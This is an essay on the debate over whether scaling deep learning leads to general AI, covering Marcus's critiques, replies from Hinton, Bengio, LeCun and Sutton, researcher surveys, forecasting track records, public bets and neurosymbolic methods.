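In September 2017 Hinton told the news site Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, the algorithm he had helped to make famous, and suggested throwing it all away and starting again. Part of his reason was that it needed large amounts of labeled data, which he said people do not need. He also did not think the brain learned by backpropagation. A month later, he, LeCun and Bengio agreed at a conference in Montreal that research on deep learning had slowed down, Synced reported. In December, Chollet wrote on Twitter that deep learning had reached diminishing returns in vision and speech, where it had brought its greatest improvements.

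The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who had won a Turing Award for his work on reasoning under uncertainty, argued in the same months that human-level AI could not emerge from learning machines that ignore cause and effect. His argument was close to Marcus's seventh concern.

Bengio gave the fullest version of the insiders' case in a lecture at NeurIPS in December 2019. He borrowed the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1 thinking, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2 thinking, which is slow and deliberate. He said deep learning had become good at System 1 and now had to handle System 2, partly so that networks would still work when the data changed.

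These admissions are good evidence that the weaknesses were real, because the people who made them had strong reasons to defend deep learning. They are much weaker evidence for Marcus's remedy, because neither Hinton nor Bengio proposed going back to hand-written symbols. Hinton wanted a learning algorithm that needed fewer labels, and Bengio wanted networks that learned to reason.

The critique also influenced government spending. In 2018 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, started a programme called Learning with Less Labels. One goal was to cut the labelled data needed to build a model by a factor of a million, which would have reduced ImageNet's 1.2 million labels to about one. Another was to adapt a model to a new setting with at most a few hundred labelled examples. In 2019 DARPA added a programme on adversarial attacks, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception.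 DARPA wanted defences that would work against many kinds of attack, because existing ones tended to stop only one kind.

Companies made the larger advance on labels, by pretraining on unlabelled text. Nobody has made a comparable advance on attacks.

### The replies of 2018 and the debate of 2019

The day after Marcus published his ten concerns, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), replied in ten tweets and called the paper disappointing. He argued that networks did more than match inputs to outputs, because a translation network reads a sentence, builds a representation of it in memory and generates the translation from that. The results, he said, were better than anything symbolic AI had produced. He also described deep learning as a new style of programming whose reusable parts researchers were still discovering,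 so later networks might not have the same limits as those of 2018.

LeCun backed him. According to Synced, LeCun suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning and said the paper had "exactly zero" valuable recommendations.

LeCun's distinction proved very important because training without labels made few-shot learning possible. But Marcus had considered such training, and he was right that it would still be data-hungry. Dietterich's example also left the dispute unsettled, because a network can translate ordinary sentences very well and still fail on new combinations of words, as Lake and Baroni's networks did when "jump" appeared in longer commands.

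Marcus debated Bengio in Montreal on December 23, 2019. By then they agreed that existing networks generalised poorly to unfamiliar situations and lacked deliberate reasoning, but they disagreed about how to add that reasoning. Marcus still wanted hybrids that combined neural networks with symbols, while Bengio wanted to keep deep learning's learned representations and find designs and training methods that would make a network reason. They also used the term "deep learning" differently. Bengio meant a broad research programme, and Marcus mostly meant the networks people had built.

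The reasoning models that appeared from 2024 look more like Bengio's plan than Marcus's, because a network learned to produce the slow reasoning itself. But Bengio had expected to need new designs suited to representing causes, while companies mainly took transformers and trained them with reinforcement learning.

### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

By 2020 Hinton was confident again. That November he told MIT Technology Review that deep learning would "be able to do everything", but that this would take several conceptual breakthroughs and a massive increase in scale. Marcus quoted the first part and said he seriously doubted it in his best-known essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus in March 2022.

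The essay attacked the scaling hypothesis. Marcus argued that the laws Kaplan and his colleagues had found described how well a network predicts words, not how well it understands them. He also argued that the laws were observations about past networks, like Moore's law for computer chips, and might stop holding. He again recommended neurosymbolic systems.

A month later, OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which produced detailed pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly wished for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". Marcus was writing about obstacles to general intelligence, but his headline invited this kind of reply, because anyone who read nothing else would take it as a prediction that progress was about to stop.

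In March 2024 Marcus reviewed the essay claim by claim in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* and marked most of the claims "still true". He admitted that scaling had helped and that he might soften the title. Several of his marks were fair, such as the one for his statement that no radiologist had lost a job to AI, but others favored him. He wrote that self-driving cars still had no commercial rollout, when Waymo had been selling driverless rides for more than three years.

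The essay's argument about prediction and understanding has held up better than the rest, because models with almost the same loss have turned out to differ widely in ability. As for the wall, the loss of OpenAI's models did level off for a time, but their abilities kept improving.

### What language researchers believed in 2022

Two months after the essay, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds language models, whether they agreed with a strong form of the scaling hypothesis. It held that scaling up "established existing techniques" with the computing power and data that could exist at any time this century would be enough to solve, for practical purposes, any important real-world problem in NLP.

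Only 17% of those who took a side agreed. The researchers had also asked everyone to guess how many would agree, and the average guess was 47%, the largest error on any question in the survey. Respondents thought their field believed in scaling much more than it did. Part of the error may come from people who had no idea and chose the middle of the scale, but that doesn't explain all of it, because respondents guessed too low on the opposing views.

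About half of the researchers surveyed (51%) agreed that solving some important problems would require strong assumptions built in by experts, such as symbolic systems. About as many (50%) thought it would require explicit representations of linguistic structure. More than 72% said the field put too much emphasis on scaling. On this evidence, about half of the researchers closest to language models shared Marcus's main positive view, although he has often described himself as an outcast in these years and did receive a lot of ridicule.

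But 57% of the same people agreed that recent work on large-scale models was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term the survey left each person to define. Someone could consistently hold both views by believing that scaling was part of the answer and that something else was needed too.

The survey's 327 respondents had each co-written at least two papers at the field's main conferences in the previous three years, and they were only about 5% of everyone who qualified. Americans were overrepresented, at 58% of respondents compared with 35% of the membership of the field's main professional association, and 73% of respondents worked in academia. More people heard about the survey through Twitter than in any other way. The wording is a bigger limitation, because a researcher who expected scaling to solve nine important problems out of ten should still have disagreed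 that it would solve "any important problem." The survey also closed in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared.

### The AAAI survey of 2025

These doubts persisted after ChatGPT's success. AAAI surveyed its community for a March 2025 report on the future of the field. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The question covered all current approaches to AI, not only the language models mentioned in the headline.

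AAAI (2025) let its 475 survey participants choose which topics to answer questions about, so the 76% probably comes from fewer people than the 475 researchers news reports usually cite. Slightly over 55% chose the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other physical systems. If the questions on AGI drew a similar share, the 76% is a share of about 150 to 260 people, all interested enough in AGI to choose the topic. Two thirds of all participants gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research. About a fifth were students.

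The survey also asked what minimum share of symbolic techniques a system would need to reason at a human level. Of those who answered, 61.8% said half or more. Their answers are hard to interpret because the share depends on what one counts. If a language model writes a ten-line program and a computer executes it a million times, the system could be considered almost entirely neural or almost entirely symbolic.

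The 17% from 2022 and the 76% from 2025 are not directly comparable, because the respondents, the goal and the wording all differed. Together they show that the strong form of the scaling hypothesis was a minority view among academic researchers both before ChatGPT and more than two years after it. They do not show whether the majority was right. Academics may see limits that companies have reasons to play down, but they also had less experience with the largest models, and the AAAI survey took place when pretraining seemed to have stalled.

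Researchers' views on slowing AI development may have shifted since the AAAI survey. The Decoder reports that 70% of its respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys' questions differ too much to measure a change, but researchers who expected progress to stall would have less reason to want it slowed.

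### Asking when instead of how

The research group AI Impacts has run a longer series of surveys of people who publish at the leading machine-learning conferences. The main question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and it leaves open how they will reach that point.

The combined forecast from the 352 respondents to the 2016 survey gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. In 2022, after six more years of deep learning, the date had barely changed, to 2060. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, a survey of 2,778 people put it at 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats it as an open question whether this shift was a response to evidence or the continuation of an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years away.

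The answers also depend heavily on wording. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 about machines that could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, the date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every *task*. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, tries to do better by repeatedly asking the same people detailed questions. It includes computer scientists, economists, people from AI companies and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the wave from April and May 2026. In that wave, AGI meant a commercial system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on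 at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this would happen, the median estimate for the year was 2050. People often quote 2050 without that condition. Combining the two medians gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, though medians do not combine exactly.

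### Forecasts checked against results

Forecasts of test scores are more useful for judging the experts, because the results are already known. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict the best scores on several tests by June 2022. They were too pessimistic about language models. Their median forecast was 12.7% for MATH, a set of competition problems, and 57.1% for the exam questions in MMLU, but the actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%. They were slightly too optimistic about robustness to attack, predicting 70.4% on CIFAR-10 pictures altered to fool the network, where the best network reached 66.6%.

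A larger contest in 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they gave to the outcomes that later occurred:

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
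| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four outcomes depended on progress in language models, so the four errors were not independent. But the same forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, and they overestimated machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air by a factor of at least 30. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

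More recent forecasts had the same problem. In April 2026, LEAP's experts predicted the longest software task an AI model could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was then 1.5 hours, and their median forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that reached 3.1 hours.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts in August and September how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The median answers were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude in November 2026.

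An event to which experts give a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so a single surprise proves little about their judgement. Their written reasons are more revealing. Many of those with low forecasts said that language models could not produce the necessary ideas and that mathematics at this level would take entirely new designs, and several mentioned neurosymbolic ones. Those with high forecasts mostly expected modest improvements to language models to be enough, in combination with tools such as Lean, a program that checks proofs, and with human collaborators. The proof came about in almost exactly that way. (Some people had given low numbers for a reason unrelated to AI, which was that the prize's rules require a wait of at least two years after publication.)

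Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. He had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and he concluded that he had also been too cautious.

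That ranking depends on the period. The company leaders would have done badly in a similar comparison for 2016 to 2021, when they were promising cars without steering wheels. Progress in 2026 was very fast, which makes anyone who always predicts rapid progress look wise, though the same person would look foolish in a slow year.

### Hinton, Hofstadter and Chollet

Some well-known researchers changed their minds in public. Hinton left Google in May 2023 and told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. In August 2025 he said five to 20 years was a reasonable bet.

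Geoffrey Hinton told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that people had once seemed to have "some kind of magic" that let them learn from a few examples, but that a trained language model could also pick up a new task very quickly. He added that GPT-4 knew far more than any person despite having many fewer connections than a brain, and suggested that backpropagation, which he had wanted to throw away six years earlier, might be a better learning algorithm than the brain's. His argument works for new tasks, but it doesn't account for the total amount of training text, and people still need far less.

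Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had doubted for decades that anything like deep learning would come close to human thought. In June 2022 he published in The Economist some questions that he and a colleague, David Bender, had put to GPT-3. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, and the model answered October 2016. Hofstadter said it was clueless about its own cluelessness. A year later, after GPT-4 came out, he said in an interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he found the experience traumatic.

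Hofstadter's reversal is evidence of how strongly GPT-4 impressed a committed sceptic, but of little else. He ran no new experiment, and years later models still made mistakes on the kind of question he had asked in 2022, such as one about a hen that lays minus four eggs.

In June 2024 Chollet said that language models mainly retrieved memorised patterns, and that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years by drawing everyone into the same line of research. That December, when OpenAI's o3 did well on his puzzles, he called it a "surprising and important" step forward and accepted that it could adapt to new tasks. By August 2025 he had shortened his forecast for AGI from about ten years to about five.

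He still did not think scaling was enough, however, and had always said that pretraining alone would not solve ARC. He changed his timeline substantially because companies had started having models search and reason while answering. In 2025 he also co-founded a company, Ndea, to combine deep learning with the automatic writing of programs.

Other forecasters have shortened their timelines because AI appears to be speeding up AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that an AI system able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress of the group, had previously given such a system a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They moved their dates after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused most of the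 speed-up. If AI helps people invent better methods, AGI could come soon even if scaling up the methods of 2020 would never have produced it.

Conversely, a person could believe that scaling will work but that the necessary chips and electricity won't be available until 2060. Earlier forecasts in newer surveys are therefore poor evidence that researchers have accepted the scaling hypothesis.

### LeCun, Sutton and Marcus

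LeCun, who dismissed Marcus's paper in 2018, became one of the most prominent critics of language models. In January 2026 he told the New York Times that the technology industry was heading towards a "dead end". NYU (2026), where he is a professor, summarised his view as a call for systems that better understand the physical world. He had recently left Meta to start a company that builds such systems.

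This is less of a reversal than it seems, because LeCun has long wanted networks to learn mostly without labels, from video and other sensory data, and he still rejects the symbols that Marcus recommends. He doubts that text can be the main source of knowledge, and that doubt has led him to at least one bad prediction. In January 2022 he said that no language model, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn from text that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. ChatGPT could answer such questions within about a year. His argument is stronger about getting robots to act on such knowledge, which is a harder test.

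Sutton's essay had encouraged many supporters of scaling, so his criticism surprised them. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models were about mimicking people and "not about figuring out what to do". He thinks an intelligent system has goals, acts, and keeps learning from the results. Language models start from a vast amount of human writing, which he regards as another case of researchers relying on human knowledge. He expects methods that learn from experience to overtake language models. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code answers part of this objection, since the model learns from whether its own attempts worked.

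In his late 2025 essay *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, Marcus cited Sutton's lecture at NeurIPS that year as a sign that the field was coming to agree with him. "I said it would never work," he wrote of scaling. "It didn't." Sutton had indeed expressed serious concerns, but he wants less built-in knowledge, while Marcus wants more and LeCun wants different data. Because they disagree about the alternative to scaling, their shared criticism of it adds little support to Marcus's own proposal.

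The essay also came out shortly before the sharpest fall in pretraining loss that OpenAI has recorded. Marcus declared dead the claim that language models would reach AGI through more data and computing power alone, and nothing in 2026 proved that claim. But his readers could easily have concluded, wrongly, that further scaling would bring little improvement.

Marcus's comments on mathematics show how his position has developed. *Math is hard* (Marcus, October 2023) discussed a network with 2 billion weights that still got many multiplications wrong after training on 50 million arithmetic records. Marcus concluded that such models do not truly understand multiplication, however much data they get. Three years later, OpenAI published a large set of new mathematical results. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the system might be "a legitimate step toward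 AGI", or it might be a clever use of Lean and artificial training data with no value outside mathematics. He complained that nobody could tell which, because OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate.

Marcus's complaint was justified, and so was much of what he wrote about the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" and stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months. He compared it to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory, which led to little outside chess. The comparison is weak because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general model that also writes programs and answers questions about law.

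### Bets

In May 2022 Elon Musk wrote that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not. Others raised the stake to $500,000, but Musk never accepted.

Miles Brundage, who had recently left a senior policy job at OpenAI, accepted a bet with Marcus at the end of 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if he loses, Brundage gives $20,000. On those terms, Brundage would need to be more than 91% sure of winning for the bet to be worth it financially.

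Some of the tasks test abilities that critics in the 2010s doubted, such as following the plot of a new film or learning an unfamiliar video game within hours. Three others require a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Brundage would lose the bet if an AI system did the other seven perfectly but failed at these three, although almost every human would fail at them too. A win for Marcus would therefore not necessarily show that AI was still brittle.

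In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander made a smaller bet, wagering $100 with a reader that within three years an image generator would handle complicated descriptions. One was a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Image generators at the time often failed to combine these familiar parts correctly, giving the key to the woman or leaving it out. To win, Alexander needed a fully correct picture for three of five descriptions, with ten attempts at each. He declared victory too early, in September 2022, and had to withdraw the claim, but models released by 2025 won him the bet. Marcus had treated such mistakes as signs of a basic flaw. This kind became less common as the models improved, though ten attempts per description is a lenient test.

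### Does a language model that runs code prove Marcus right?

Marcus's case that he was right is strongest on symbols. In July 2025 he wrote that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI, because both did better when they could write and run code. He made the same point about Lean after the Riemann proof. A language model that uses code or logic does fit the usual definition of a neurosymbolic system.

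The label "neurosymbolic" can be applied very broadly. In *'Not on the Best Path'*, an interview by Hoffmann for the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, Marcus called AlphaFold neurosymbolic. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a neural network whose designers built in knowledge of chemistry and geometry. If that is enough, the 2012 ImageNet network might qualify too, because convolution builds in knowledge about pictures. Marcus has also applied the label to systems that look up documents before answering. When almost every successful system counts as neurosymbolic, their success is weak evidence that anyone needed to follow his advice.

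A better test is to compare the same network with and without symbolic tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, xAI reported that Grok 4 scored about 25% without tools and 39% with them. This large gain supports Marcus, although the tools included web search as well as code. But the model still reached about two thirds of the higher score without tools.

The same tools are also more useful to a better-trained network. The programming language Python dates from 1991 and Lean from 2013, but GPT-3 could not have done much with either. Language models could use them well only after better training, and most of that training was of the kind Marcus expected to disappoint.

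At the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard with systems that worked in formal languages, including Lean. People first translated the problems into these languages, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. In 2025 both Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard with language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical English, within the time limit for human contestants. These models did not use a proof checker, so symbolic tools were evidently not necessary for reasoning at that level.

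Symbolic tools may still be necessary for longer work. The Riemann proof runs to 250,000 pages, too long for any group of people to check reliably by hand. Marcus points out that it relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over many years. This use of human knowledge in symbolic form is the best example so far of what he has recommended since the 1990s. He is also right that most fields have no comparable library.

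His older claim was stronger. In the same interview he said that a network that approximates a function has not learned it, and that networks never grasp the abstract meaning of concepts such as "even number". But the network itself writes the rules, as GPT-6 Astra did in its notes on the ARC games, and a code interpreter or proof checker only executes them.

Bengio could claim at least as much credit as Marcus, since he expected networks to learn deliberate reasoning themselves. The evidence favours Marcus's view that symbols are valuable for exact and checkable work, and Bengio's view that the ability to use them would come from learning.
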